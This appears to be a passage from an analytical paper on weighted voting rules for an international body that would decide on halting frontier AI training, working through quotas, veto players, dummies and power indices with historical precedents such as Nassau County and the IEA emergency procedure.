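| Quota | Reference (US 72, China 10, others 8, 6, 4) | High-concentration (US 85, China 12, others 1, 1, 1) | Diffused (US 45, China 25, others 12, 10, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | US dictator | US dictator | no dictator or veto player |
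| 60% | US dictator | US dictator | veto: US |
| Two thirds | US dictator | US dictator | veto: US |
| 75% | veto: US | US dictator | veto: US |
| 80% | veto: US | US dictator | veto: US, China |
| 85% | veto: US | US dictator | veto: US, China |
| 90% | veto: US | veto: US, China | veto: US, China, Member 3 |
| 95% | veto: US, China, Members 3 and 4 | veto: US, China | veto: all five members |

In the reference distribution, the usual quotas for important decisions, two thirds and 75%, fall on either side of the American share. At two thirds, the United States is a dictator and the other members are dummies. At 75%, it needs one partner. China gains a veto when the quota is above 90%, Member 3 above 92%, Member 4 above 94% and Member 5 above 96%.

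In the high-concentration distribution, the United States is a dictator at quotas up to 85%. It is the only veto player at quotas above 85% and up to 88%, and China also has a veto above 88%. The three small members have a veto only above 99%, which in practice means unanimity.

The proof does not apply to the diffused distribution, the only one in which the United States has less than half the votes. At a simple majority, the United States has no veto under this distribution, because the other four members together have 55%. All four must agree to start a halt without the United States, since losing even Member 5 would leave them with 47%. The United States can start a halt with any one of the four.

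Supermajority rules then help the United States, which regains its veto at any quota above 55%. States that moved from a simple majority to two thirds to restrain the largest member would instead give it the power to block. China also gains a veto at any quota above 75%.

Some of the results for the reference distribution depend on the estimate of compute. When compute is measured by location, estimates of the American share range from 64 to 78%. Across that range, the United States is a dictator at a quota of 60% and is not one at 80%. At two thirds and at 75%, it is a dictator on the high estimate but not on the low one. China's position also depends on the estimate. The low American estimate gives China 18%, which is enough for a veto at both 85% and 90%. Only the American veto holds in every row across the whole range.

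### "At least" or "more than"

Whether China has a veto could depend on how the treaty words a 90% quota. In the reference distribution, the voters other than China together have exactly 90% of the votes. They can start a halt without China if it needs "at least 90%", but not if it needs "more than 90%", so China has a veto only under the second wording.

Under a "more than" rule, a member can pass a proposal alone if s > q and block one alone if s ≥ 1 − q. Switching from "at least" to "more than" affects only members whose share exactly equals the quota or its complement, but the table includes such members. In the high-concentration distribution, the United States has 85%, so it is a dictator under "at least 85%" but needs another member's vote under "more than 85%". In the diffused distribution, China has 25%, so it has no veto under "at least 75%" but has one under "more than 75%".

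Real voting rules commonly use both "at least" and "more than", sometimes in the same document. ICMA's *Standard CACs Pari Passu and Creditor Engagement Provisions* (2015) contains model terms for government bonds, whose holders vote in proportion to the amount they own. Changes to the most important terms need "at least 75 per cent" of the outstanding amount, while other changes need "more than 50 per cent".

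Exact ties would be rare if the treaty calculated shares to several decimal places. A Chinese share of 10.2% would carry a veto under either wording, and a share of 9.8% would not carry one under either. Ties would be much more common if the treaty rounded weights to whole percentages, so the drafters should settle the rounding rule and the wording of the quota together. They should also avoid treating two thirds and 67% as the same quota, because a member with 66.8% is a dictator at two thirds but needs a partner at 67%.

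The treaty must also specify what the quota is a percentage of. The results above assume it is a percentage of all votes, including those of absent members. Bond terms under English law often count only the votes at a meeting. The IMF's *Collective Action Clauses* (2003) calculates that, if a first meeting fails for lack of attendance, holders of only 19% of a bond can change its key terms at the next one. Only a quarter of the holders, by value, have to attend that second meeting, and the change needs 75% of the votes there. If a trigger body with the reference weights counted only the votes present, and Members 3, 4 and 5 stayed away, the United States would have 72 of 82 votes, or about 88%, and would be a dictator at a quota of 85%.

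### Quotas below half

A member with a share s of more than half the votes has a veto unless the others can reach the quota q without it. This requires q to be no higher than 1 − s, which is always below half. The limit is 28% in the reference distribution and 15% in the high-concentration one.

A low quota can still require broad agreement. At 28%, a halt against American wishes needs the votes of all four other members. At 24% it can pass without Member 5, and at 18% it can pass without China. At 10%, China can start a halt alone. The trigger body could therefore use the quota to set how many states must agree to overrule the United States.

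A quota set to remove the American veto would need some margin for error. If the American share were actually 78%, the others would have only 22%, and a quota of 28% would leave the veto in place.

A low quota also lets the United States start a halt alone. Only a quota above 72% removes that power, and only a quota of 28% or less removes its veto, so no quota removes both. China might well dislike a rule that let the United States freeze everyone's training while American developers were ahead, but a simple majority gives the United States the same power and a veto too.

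The usual objection to such quotas is that two opposed coalitions could both win. With a quota of 28% in the reference distribution, the United States alone is a winning coalition, and so are the other four members together. The HKUST notes require a quota of more than half to rule this out. The Macmillan chapter illustrates the problem with a film committee whose faculty adviser has 2 votes and whose two students have 1 each. If the quota were 2, the students could choose one film and the adviser another for the same evening.

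This version of the objection doesn't apply to a one-sided vote on a halt, where the only proposal is that AI has reached the trigger. If the four smaller members vote "yes" and the United States votes "no", the proposal has its 28% and the halt begins. The American votes, however many there are, don't support a rival proposal, so they count only as votes not cast in favour. Napel gives a similar parliamentary example, in which less than a majority can set up a commission of inquiry.

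The objection does apply if the trigger body uses the same low quota to choose between alternatives. One coalition could then pass a halt on all frontier training while another passed a halt on only the largest runs. A treaty can avoid this by fixing the terms of the halt in advance and leaving the body a single yes-or-no question. That question must always be whether the trigger has been reached, because a vote on whether it has not been reached would let opponents of a halt win with the low quota.

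A more serious problem arises after the halt has begun. Kurz (2018) warns in *Importance in systems with interval decisions* that if a coalition and its complement can both win, they can take turns changing the status quo. If starting and ending a halt each took 28% of the vote, the four smaller members could start one and the United States could end it the same day.

Vermeule (2005), in *Submajority Rules*, argues that this danger is manageable. Rules that let a minority act are more common than people assume. One fifth of the members present can force a recorded vote in either house of the US Congress, four of the nine Supreme Court justices can put a case on the court's agenda, and many international organisations let a minority of members call an emergency session. Vermeule describes two ways to keep the majority from undoing the result, which are protecting the minority's decision with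 other rules or norms, and using low quotas only for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as publishing information.

Developers can start training again as soon as a halt ends, so a halt is not hard to reverse and would need a protective rule. It is also a much weightier decision than those in most of Vermeule's examples, where a majority must discuss or disclose something but still makes the final decision.

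Government bonds offer a closer parallel. If a government defaults, its bondholders can vote to demand immediate repayment of the whole debt, a step called acceleration. The Group of Ten's *Report of the G-10 Working Group on Contractual Clauses* (2002) recommended that holders of 25% of a bond should be able to require acceleration, and that cancelling it should take a majority or a supermajority of no more than two thirds. According to the IMF paper, bonds under New York law already typically required 25% to accelerate and more than 50% to reverse the decision, though some required 75%.

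Separate quotas for starting and ending a halt would solve the problem of alternating votes, but the bond figures would not all suit a trigger body. Suppose it takes 25% to start a halt and two thirds to end it. In the reference distribution, the four smaller members could start a halt with their combined 28%, but the United States could end it alone with its 72%, so the low quota would achieve little more than a delay. If ending the halt took 75%, the United States would need the support of at least one of the members that had just voted to start it.

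If starting a halt takes a share a of the votes, the members outside the coalition that started it have at most 1 − a. If the quota for ending the halt is higher than 1 − a, they cannot end it without help from that coalition. Drafters of bond terms had reason to choose a lower figure, because they wanted the majority to be able to stop a disruptive minority. A trigger body with a low starting quota would have the opposite aim. A higher figure would serve that aim but make a mistaken halt harder to end.

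The bond rules also include a safeguard that would be difficult to copy. Holders of 25% can demand early repayment only after the borrower has defaulted. A missed payment is usually easy to establish, but it is harder to establish that an AI model has reached a dangerous level of capability. With a quota of 28% or less, members with little frontier training of their own could therefore begin a halt on weak evidence.

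## Finding members whose votes never matter, and measuring the influence of the rest

Unlike the tests for dictators and veto players, the test for a dummy has to take account of how everyone else's votes add up.

### Listing the minimal winning coalitions

A minimal winning coalition is a winning coalition that would lose if any one of its members left. Listing all the minimal winning coalitions identifies the dummies, which are the members that appear in none of them.

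*Complexity of comparison of influence of players in simple games* proves that this method works. A member of a minimal winning coalition is critical there, so it cannot be a dummy. Conversely, if a member is critical in some larger winning coalition, we can remove the others one at a time for as long as the coalition still wins. The coalition needs the critical member at every step, so we end with a minimal winning coalition that includes it.

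In the reference distribution with a quota of 85%, the United States has 72% and needs 13 more percentage points. It can get them from China and any one of the other three members, or from Members 3 and 4 together, which makes four minimal winning coalitions. Every member belongs to at least one of these, so there are no dummies, although Member 5 matters only as a partner for the United States and China.

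A quicker test for a single member with w votes is whether any combination of the other members falls short of the quota by w votes or fewer. If none does, the member can never be critical and is a dummy. The HKUST lecture notes *Mathematical Models in Economics and Finance* give the example [16: 12, 6, 6, 4, 3]. The member with 3 votes is a dummy because it would need partners with a total of 13, 14 or 15 votes, and no combination of 12, 6, 6 and 4 adds up to any of these.

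The same notes prove that a member with no more votes than a dummy is also a dummy. So it makes sense to test members from smallest to largest and stop at the first that is not a dummy. Dummies can't gain influence by all voting the same way, because a winning coalition still wins if its dummies leave one after another.

### Dummies without a dictator

Dummies can arise even when no member can decide alone. This happens under each of the three distributions for at least one quota a treaty might plausibly use.

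| Distribution and quota | Minimal winning coalitions | Dummies |
|---|---|---|
| Diffused, two thirds | US and China (70); US, Member 3 and Member 4 (67) | Member 5 (8%) |
| High-concentration, 90% | US and China (97) | Members 3, 4 and 5 (1% each) |
| Reference, 95% | US, China, Member 3 and Member 4 (96) | Member 5 (4%) |

In the diffused distribution, Member 5 has 8% of the compute but no influence. The United States and China together don't need its vote. If China votes "no", the United States needs both Member 3 and Member 4, and the three have enough compute without Member 5. Replacing either Member 3 or Member 4 with Member 5 leaves the coalition at 65% or less.

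That result depends on the United States, Member 3 and Member 4 together exceeding the quota by a third of a percentage point. If the treaty required "more than 67%" instead of two thirds, the three would fall short and need Member 5's support to win without China.

With a 90% threshold, the high-concentration distribution is effectively a two-member body. The United States and China each have a veto and together have 97%, so no other member's vote can matter. At 86%, the United States needs one more percentage point, which any of the other four members can supply, so a member with 1% has exactly the same opportunities as China with 12%. At 89%, the three small members are dummies, because together they can bring the United States only to 88%.

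In the reference distribution with a 95% quota, Member 5 is a dummy. The first four members hold 96% between them, so they can meet the quota without Member 5. Each of the four has a veto, so Member 5 cannot replace any of them. This is the least intuitive of the three cases, because a quota that high seems to require everyone. If the quota rises from 96% to 97%, Member 5 goes directly from dummy to veto player.

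Errors in the compute estimates could change Member 5's status as a dummy under a 95% quota. It is still a dummy if the United States has 64% and China 18%. But if the United States has 78% and the others shrink in proportion, Member 4 falls to about 4.7% and loses its veto. The United States, China and Member 3 then have about 92%, and either Member 4 or Member 5 can take them past the quota.

### Larger bodies

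Five members can form only 32 coalitions, counting the empty one, so the lists above take a few minutes to make by hand. A body of 190 states would have more than 10^57. No computer could check them one by one, but that isn't necessary because many coalitions have the same total weight.

The usual method, dynamic programming, adds one member at a time and records how many coalitions have each total. A test of Member 5 in the reference distribution leaves it out and starts with the empty coalition, whose total is 0. Adding Member 4 gives totals of 0 and 6. Adding Member 3 gives 0, 6, 8 and 14, and adding China gives 0, 6, 8, 10, 14, 16, 18 and 24. Adding the United States keeps these eight totals and creates eight more, which are 72, 78, 80, 82, 86, 88, 90 and 96.

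This one list is enough to check every quota. Member 5 has 4 votes, so at a 95% quota it is critical only if its partners' votes total at least 91 and less than 95. No total on the list falls in that range, so Member 5 is a dummy. At 85%, the range is from 81 to just under 85. Only 82 falls within it, so Member 5 is critical once. At 90%, 86 and 88 fall within the range, so Member 5 is critical twice.

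Napel describes an algebraic version of the same idea, the generating function method, which Mann and Shapley applied to the US Electoral College in 1962. The number of steps grows with the number of members multiplied by the total number of votes. If 190 states have weights given as percentages to two decimal places, the total is 10,000 votes, and building one table takes about two million additions, which an ordinary laptop can do almost instantly.

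Matsui and Matsui proved in 2001 that deciding whether a member has any voting power is NP-complete in general, as de Raaij, Duchin and colleagues (2026) note in *How Banzhaf Makes a Victor*. Nobody has found a method guaranteed to solve every case quickly, and such a method would also quickly solve a large family of other hard problems. The difficulty comes from weights with very many digits, which can give almost every coalition a different total, so a treaty can avoid it by rounding the weights.

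Rounding also helps if it gives many small states the same weight. Aziz and Paterson (2008), in *Computing voting power in easy weighted voting games*, give a fast method for games with few distinct weights. The method needs only the number of members of each weight in a coalition, not their identities. The high-concentration distribution has three distinct weights, so its 32 coalitions reduce to 16 types.

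Random sampling of coalitions is a common shortcut for estimating voting power in large bodies, but it is a poor way to identify dummies. A small state might be critical in only one coalition out of a billion, which a sample would almost certainly miss, so the state would wrongly appear to have no influence.

### Luxembourg and Nassau County

Governments have created dummies by accident. From 1958 to 1972, the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community used the rule [12: 4, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1]. Germany, France and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. Luxembourg's vote could matter only if the other members in favour had exactly 11 votes between them, which was impossible because each had an even number.

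Textbooks often omit a second voting rule. Mayer (2018), in *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC*, points out that the 12-vote rule applied only when the Council acted on a proposal from the European Commission. Other decisions by weighted vote needed 12 votes and the approval of at least four of the six states. Germany, France and Italy had the votes but were only three states, so Luxembourg was critical in one coalition, the one it formed with those three.

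Mayer also argues that Luxembourg had influence that counting coalitions would not show. When France boycotted the Council in 1965, Luxembourg's prime minister, Pierre Werner, kept the governments in contact, and in 1966 he chaired the meetings that produced a compromise. A dummy in the trigger body could likewise broker a deal or supply expert evidence, but it would have to rely on persuasion.

The other well-known case is the Board of Supervisors of Nassau County, New York, whose six members had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes. A proposal needed 58 of the 115 votes. Any two of the three largest members had at least 59, while any one of them plus all three smaller members had at most 56. The supervisors for North Hempstead, Long Beach and Glen Cove were therefore dummies, even though North Hempstead had 18% of the votes. John Banzhaf used the county as his example in the 1965 article *Weighted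 Voting Doesn't Work*, which introduced the index that now carries his name, according to Macmillan's *Suggested Readings*.

New York's highest court cited the article in *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors* (1967), warning that giving members votes in proportion to population could have hidden defects. In 1972 Nassau County adopted a law that measured a supervisor's power by the mathematical possibility of casting a decisive vote, and guaranteed every town and city some power. The new votes were 35, 35, 32, 23, 3 and 2, and most measures needed 71 of the 130 to pass, according to *League of Women Voters of Nassau County v. Nassau County Board* (1984), a Second Circuit federal appeals ruling on a later version of the system.

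The new quota mattered more than the new votes. With a simple majority of 66, any two of the three largest members, who had 35, 35 and 32 votes, would still have won, and the same three members would still have been dummies. At 71, no two members could win by themselves, because even the two largest had only 70 votes between them, so each of the others could be critical. Those two were the supervisors of the town of Hempstead, who represented 56% of the county's residents but could no longer pass a measure without another member.

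### How often dummies arise

Barthélémy, Lepelley and Martin (2013), in *On the likelihood of dummy players in weighted majority games*, calculated a "surprisingly high" probability that a small voting body has a dummy. Later calculations for three, four and five members showed that this probability depends heavily on the quota. Barthélémy and Martin (2020), in *Dummy players and the quota in weighted voting games*, extended the analysis to bodies of up to 15 members.

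The calculations for three to five members treat every admissible voting game as equally likely. Compute is distributed much less evenly than that, so the exact probabilities don't carry over to a trigger body, but the sensitivity to the quota still applies. In the diffused distribution, Member 5 has an 8% share. As the quota rises, it alternates between being able to affect the result (at 60%, 75% and 85%) and being a dummy (at two thirds and 80%).

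Choosing the quota can therefore be a way to deprive a particular state of influence. *The Shapley Value as a Function of the Quota in Weighted Voting Games* (Zick, Skopalik and Elkind, 2011) builds on a 2008 result by Zuckerman and colleagues, who showed that changing the quota can greatly alter a member's power. Zuckerman and colleagues also found an efficient way to check whether there is a quota that would make a given member a dummy, which is useful because checking one particular quota can be hard.

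We can check whether any quota makes a member a dummy by listing the other members from smallest to largest. Such a quota exists if one of them has more votes than the tested member and all the earlier members on the list combined. In the diffused distribution, Member 4 has 10% and the others have 8, 12, 25 and 45. Each is small enough (45, for example, is less than 8 + 12 + 25 + 10), so Member 4 is not a dummy at any quota. Member 5 is a dummy at some quota, because it has only 8% and the smallest of the others has 10%.

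In the reference distribution, the United States holds 72% of the weight, so at majority quotas up to 72% it is a dictator and every other member is a dummy. At higher quotas, only Member 5 can be a dummy, which happens when the quota is above 76% and up to 78%, or above 94% and up to 96%. A state in that position should ask for a different quota before it signs.

### Two indices of voting power

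Members that are not dummies can still differ greatly in influence. A power index measures this influence by giving each member a score, and the scores add up to 1. The two most widely used indices, Banzhaf and Shapley–Shubik, both give a dummy a score of zero, as *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) notes.

For the Banzhaf index, count the winning coalitions in which each member is critical, then divide by the total for all members:

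Banzhaf index of member i = ηᵢ / (η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₙ)

where ηᵢ is member i's count. At a quota of 75% in the reference distribution, the United States wins with any partner. The other four members can form 15 different groups to join it, so there are 15 winning coalitions and the United States is critical in all of them. Each other member is critical only when it is the sole partner, which happens once. The total is 19, so the United States scores 15/19 and each of the others 1/19. China's 10% is worth no more than Member 5's 4%.

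At 85% there are nine winning coalitions. The United States is again critical in all nine, China in five, Members 3 and 4 in three each, and Member 5 in one, for a total of 21 critical positions.

The Shapley–Shubik index uses orders instead of coalitions. Suppose the members declare their support for a halt one after another, perhaps from the most to the least enthusiastic. The pivotal member is the one whose votes bring the total up to the quota. The index is the fraction of all possible orders in which a member is pivotal:

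Shapley–Shubik index of member i = (orders in which i is pivotal) / n!

Five members can be ordered in 120 ways. At 75%, the United States is pivotal unless it comes first, so it scores 4/5, or 0.80. Any other member is pivotal only if it comes second, right after the United States, so it scores 1/5 × 1/4, or 0.05.

At the 85% threshold, the United States is never pivotal in first or second place, because its 72% plus the largest other share is only 82%. It is pivotal in third place if the two members before it hold at least 13% together, as four of the six possible pairs do. It is always pivotal in fourth or fifth place. Its score is therefore (4/6 + 1 + 1)/5, or about 0.533. China scores 0.200, Members 3 and 4 score 0.117 each, and Member 5 scores 0.033.

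The table gives both indices as percentages, with Banzhaf first.

| Quota | US (72) | China (10) | Member 3 (8) | Member 4 (6) | Member 5 (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 75% | 79 / 80 | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 | 5 / 5 |
| 80% | 62 / 70 | 14 / 12 | 14 / 12 | 5 / 3 | 5 / 3 |
| 85% | 43 / 53 | 24 / 20 | 14 / 12 | 14 / 12 | 5 / 3 |
| 90% | 33 / 43 | 22 / 18 | 22 / 18 | 11 / 10 | 11 / 10 |
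| 95% | 25 / 25 | 25 / 25 | 25 / 25 | 25 / 25 | 0 / 0 |

The American score falls steadily as the quota rises, but the other members' scores change unevenly. Member 5 has about a tenth of the power at a 90% quota, which is more than twice its share of the votes, and none at 95%. *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* describes the quota's effect on the power of a member with fixed weight as highly erratic.

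### Separating the power to start a halt from the power to block one

Both indices have a serious weakness for this purpose. They give the United States the same score at quotas of 28% and 75%, even though these rules are very different for a government deciding whether to join. The United States is a passer without a veto at the lower quota, and has a veto but needs a partner at the higher one.

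The sociologist James Coleman proposed three measures that keep the two powers apart. *A Special Class of TU games* defines them in terms of W, the number of winning coalitions, and the 2ⁿ coalitions that n members can form:

- The power of the body to act is W / 2ⁿ, the share of all coalitions that win.
- A member's power to prevent action is ηᵢ / W, the share of winning coalitions that would lose without it.
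- A member's power to initiate action is ηᵢ / (2ⁿ − W), the share of losing coalitions that it could turn into winning ones by joining.

A veto player always scores 1 on the power to prevent action, and a passer always scores 1 on the power to initiate it. In the reference distribution the results are:

| Quota | Winning coalitions, of 32 | Power of the body to act | US power to prevent | US power to initiate |
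|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 17 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Two thirds | 16 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 15 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 80% | 13 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 85% | 9 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| 90% | 6 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| 95% | 2 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

The American scores on the two indices therefore fall steeply only because the United States has less power to start a halt. A negotiator who cited the Banzhaf index to claim that a 90% quota cuts American power to a third would be leaving out the veto.

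The measure for the whole body, the share of coalitions that win, falls as the quota rises. Under a dictator, half of all coalitions win, because half of them include the dictator. Raising the quota to 75% removes only one winning coalition, the United States on its own. At 85%, just over a quarter of coalitions can start a halt, and at 90% fewer than a fifth can.

### What the scores assume

The Banzhaf index and Coleman's measures assume that each member votes "yes" or "no" with equal probability, independently of the others. The Shapley–Shubik index assumes that every order in which the members might come to support a halt is equally likely.

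Neither assumption would hold in a real vote on an AI halt, because allies would consult each other and the state with the most training to lose would always have a reason to vote "no". Coleman's 0.19 at a quota of 90% is therefore not a 19% chance of a halt.

Napel recommends the Banzhaf index for yes-or-no votes on a proposal from outside, and the Shapley–Shubik index when members shape the proposal themselves. A vote on a trigger whose terms the treaty has already fixed is of the first kind. But there is also a good argument for using the Shapley–Shubik index here. Napel notes that its scores also result from assuming that all members vote "yes" with the same unknown probability, with every value of that probability equally likely. This reasonably describes states looking at the same test results, since stronger evidence makes all of them more likely to vote for a halt.

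Data from other settings do not settle which index to use. De Raaij and colleagues cite one study in which US presidential election results fitted neither index's assumptions, and another in which the Banzhaf index matched accounts of who really controls British companies better than the other index did.

### One large member and very many small ones

A real trigger body could have many more small members than the reference distribution. A formula due to John Milnor and Lloyd Shapley covers the extreme case, in which one large member faces a very large number of tiny ones. If the large member has a share s, cannot reach the quota q alone and has a veto, its Shapley–Shubik index is

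(1 − q) / (1 − s)

The formula follows from the random order. Suppose a fraction t of the small members have already declared their support when the large member's turn comes. Those members hold t(1 − s) of the votes. The large member is pivotal if adding its share s brings the total to at least q, so t must be at least (q − s)/(1 − s). Every value of t from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so the probability is 1 − (q − s)/(1 − s), which simplifies to the formula.

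With an American share of 72%, the index is 0.25/0.28, or about 0.89, at a quota of 75%, and 0.15/0.28, or about 0.54, at 85%. With five members, it was 0.80 and 0.53. Breaking up the other members raises the US index at 75% but barely changes it at 85%. At 75%, the United States needs only 3 points from other members. With four others, it fails to be pivotal whenever it declares first, which happens a fifth of the time. With thousands, it fails to be pivotal only if it declares before about 11% of them have.

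China is too large to count as one of the tiny members. If it keeps its 10% and very many states share the remaining 18%, the same reasoning at a quota of 85% gives about 0.52 for the United States, 0.25 for China and 0.23 for all the other states together. China's influence is about 5 percentage points higher than in the five-member game, with the gain coming mostly from the small states.

The Banzhaf index behaves very differently in such a body. If thousands of small members each vote as if by tossing a coin, almost exactly half of their combined 28% will be "yes" votes. Added to the American 72%, that makes 86%. With a quota of 85%, the result nearly always follows the American vote, so the index gives the United States practically all the power. With a quota of 87%, a halt nearly always fails however the United States votes, so the index gives it practically none. Yet its real position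 is the same at both quotas, since it has a veto and needs about half of the small members' votes to start a halt.

In *Subjectivity in the Valuation of Games*, Weber treats such jumps, called pitfall points, as a reason not to use the Banzhaf index at all. The Shapley–Shubik index is safer for a trigger body with a high quota and dozens of small members.

### Setting votes to match a power index

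Drafters might want to work backwards, choosing votes so that each state's voting power matches its share of compute. Counties in New York do this with population, because the Iannucci ruling requires voting power to correspond roughly to it. De Raaij and colleagues studied the results after Ontario County commissioned one of them to calculate its weights.

For decisions that require three quarters of the votes, the town of Victor, with 14.1% of the population, needed 26.5% of the votes for its Banzhaf index to match its population share. Any share of the votes above 25% gives a veto. In seven of the sixteen counties examined, matching the index to population at that quota gives the largest town a veto that its population alone would not justify.

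They also cite an earlier calculation for the executive directors of the International Monetary Fund. At a quota of 85%, the United States had 17.5% of the votes but only 6.5% of the Banzhaf power. It would have needed 67.5% of the votes to raise its power to 17.5%. A trigger body that used this method with a high quota could give its largest member a far larger share of the votes than its share of compute, in order to make its power proportional to its compute.

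The coin-toss assumption is again the cause. At a high quota, a proposal passes only in the rare case that far more than half the votes are "yes", and large members have disproportionately little power in those cases. De Raaij and colleagues propose an adaptive Banzhaf index, in which each member votes "yes" with a probability equal to the quota. For the reference distribution at 85%, that gives the United States about 66%, China 16%, Members 3 and 4 about 9% each and Member 5 about 1%. The United States holds 72% of the votes, which is much closer to this 66% than to the 43% the ordinary index gives it.

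The adaptive index assumes that every state, including the United States, would vote for a halt 85% of the time, only because the treaty set the quota at 85%. It can also give different scores to rules that work identically. In the reference distribution, quotas of 75% and 76% have the same winning coalitions but different adaptive index scores.

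## Deciding what the vote is on and who may take part

Every vote tested so far has been on one proposal, that AI has reached the trigger. A treaty could instead leave that finding to a technical secretariat and let members vote only on whether to reject it. The treaty also needs a way to end a halt. The same weights and quota can protect continued training in one of these votes and the halt in another.

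### One set of weights, three questions

The table uses the reference distribution, in which the United States has 72% of the votes.

| Proposal | If the vote falls short of the quota | US position at two thirds | US position at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has reached the trigger | training continues | starts or prevents a halt alone | prevents a halt alone, needs a partner to start one |
| Reject the secretariat's finding | the halt begins | cancels or upholds the finding alone | upholds the finding alone, needs a partner to cancel it |
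| Lift the halt | the halt continues | ends or keeps the halt alone | keeps the halt alone, needs a partner to end it |

The arithmetic is the same in every row, but the effect of a veto depends on what members vote on. A member that can veto declaring the trigger reached can keep training going. A veto over rejecting a finding or lifting a halt can only keep a halt in place. An American government that wants to go on training is therefore safe at 75% if members vote on the trigger, but not if they vote on rejecting a finding.

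### Rejecting a finding

Suppose a finding takes effect unless members with at least a share q of the votes reject it. If the members that support the finding have a combined share c, the rest have 1 − c. The finding stands if the rest fall short of the quota:

1 − c < q, or c > 1 − q

This is the veto test applied to a group instead of a single member. Requiring 75% of the votes to reject a halt therefore has the same effect as letting members who together hold more than 25% start one.

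The United States can cancel a halt alone whenever its share is at least q. It can do so when q is two thirds, because the finding's supporters need more than a third of the votes and the other four members have only 28%. When q is 75%, supporters need more than 25%, so the four can uphold the finding if they all support it. If even Member 5 leaves them, they have only 24% and the halt is cancelled. When q is 90%, supporters need more than 10%, so any two of the four are enough, except Members 4 and 5, which together have exactly 10%.

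Raising the quota for rejecting the secretariat's finding that the trigger has been reached makes a halt easier to start. Raising the quota in a vote to declare the trigger reached has the opposite effect. If the rejection quota is high enough, even a member with a majority of the votes cannot stop a halt alone. A high rejection quota does not let smaller members start a halt on thin evidence, as a very low starting quota would, because they can only defend a finding the secretariat has already made.

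The quota needs a margin for error. If the United States has a 78% share, the highest estimate by location, it could cancel a finding alone under a 75% rule. An 80% quota would prevent that, but not in the high-concentration distribution, where the United States has 85%.

A member that stays away in effect supports the finding if the quota is a share of all votes, but helps the side trying to overturn it if the quota is a share of the votes cast. If the quota is 75% of the votes cast and only Member 5 is absent, the United States would hold 72 of the 96 votes, exactly 75%, and could cancel the halt without a partner.

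### Lifting a halt

A treaty that requires a high quota to reject a finding can undo that protection by making halts easy to lift. If rejecting a finding takes 75% of the votes but lifting a halt takes only two thirds, the United States can lift a halt the day after the other four members have upheld it.

As with a low starting quota, the remedy is to set the quota for ending the halt high enough, here at least as high as the rejection quota. With a 75% quota for both votes, the United States needs a partner each time. But the other four members then cannot lift a halt without the United States, even if the halt has served its purpose.

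An expiry date guards against an endless halt, but it also changes the default again. If votes are weighted by compute and a halt lapses unless members with 75% of the votes renew it, the United States can end it alone by voting "no". Lowering the threshold to a simple majority wouldn't change this, since the other members together have only 28%.

### The oil-supply rule of the International Energy Agency

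The closest working example is the International Energy Agency (IEA). A group of industrial countries created it after the 1973–74 oil crisis and agreed to cut consumption and share oil in an emergency. Their treaty, available as Likumi.lv's *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (2022), applies when the group's daily oil supply falls, or can reasonably be expected to fall, by at least 7% of its normal consumption. Each country must then cut its consumption by 7%, or by 10% if the shortfall reaches 12%.

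A finding leads to these measures as follows:

1. The Secretariat consults oil companies, finds that the shortfall has occurred or is likely, and reports this to the member countries immediately.
2. A committee of senior government officials meets within 48 hours to check the data, and has another 48 hours to report.
3. The Governing Board, made up of ministers or their delegates, meets within 48 hours of that report. It then has 48 hours to reject the measures, limit them or change their timing, which takes a special majority.
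4. If no special majority forms, the measures stand and the countries must carry them out within 15 days.

In the IEA's 2022 voting table, each of 30 countries has 3 general votes, and another 100 votes are divided among them according to oil consumption. The United States has 42 of those 100, which gives it 45 of the 190 votes in all. Tractatenblad's *Overeenkomst inzake een Internationaal Energieprogramma* (2022), the Dutch official publication of the amended articles, has the same figures. The table leaves out Norway, which takes part under a separate agreement, and Latvia, which the IEA (2026) now lists as a member.

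Rejecting a finding about the whole group takes at least 60% of the combined votes, which is 114, and at least 68 general votes, which means 23 countries. The United States has under 24% of the combined votes, so it cannot reject a finding alone. Any eight countries can uphold a finding, however little oil they use. Fewer large countries can also uphold one. For example, the United States, Japan, Germany and France could do so together, because the other 26 countries have only 109 combined votes.

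A separate rule covers a shortfall that hits one country, as an embargo might. Rejecting a finding that such a shortfall exists takes 81 general votes, or 27 of the 30 countries. Oil use does not count, so the United States and Luxembourg have equal votes. The affected country needs three allies to block a rejection.

The treaty's rules for lifting emergency measures also meet the condition. The Board can end the measures on its own initiative, but only by the same special majority that it needs to reject a finding. When the Secretariat finds that supplies have recovered, the measures end unless a special majority keeps them. Reviving measures that the Board has rejected is easier because it takes only an ordinary majority, which is 60% of the combined votes and half of the general votes cast.

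If the Secretariat does nothing, any country can ask it for a finding. If 72 hours pass without one, the country can take the matter to the committee and then to the Board, which can activate the measures by ordinary majority. The United States has no veto there either, since the other countries have 145 of the 190 votes.

### Why the founders gave the finding to a secretariat

In the 1973–74 oil crisis, the industrial countries could respond together only through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which needed unanimity, so any member could block a response. According to the second volume of the official history of the International Energy Agency (IEA), the agency's founders wanted the process to start with a technical finding by international civil servants instead of a political decision, and governments to be able to overrule that finding only by a large majority.

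According to the first volume, also by the IEA, the founders did not want either the United States or the European Communities to be able to carry or block an ordinary majority vote alone. They set the special majority high to protect the Secretariat's finding from political reversal.

The procedure has been used little, despite its careful design. By 1994 the Secretariat had never made a finding, even in the crisis of 1979–81. In the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, the Board acted under its general powers instead. The IEA (2012) describes these more flexible arrangements as a supplement to the treaty and says consultation on a joint response can take as little as 24 hours.

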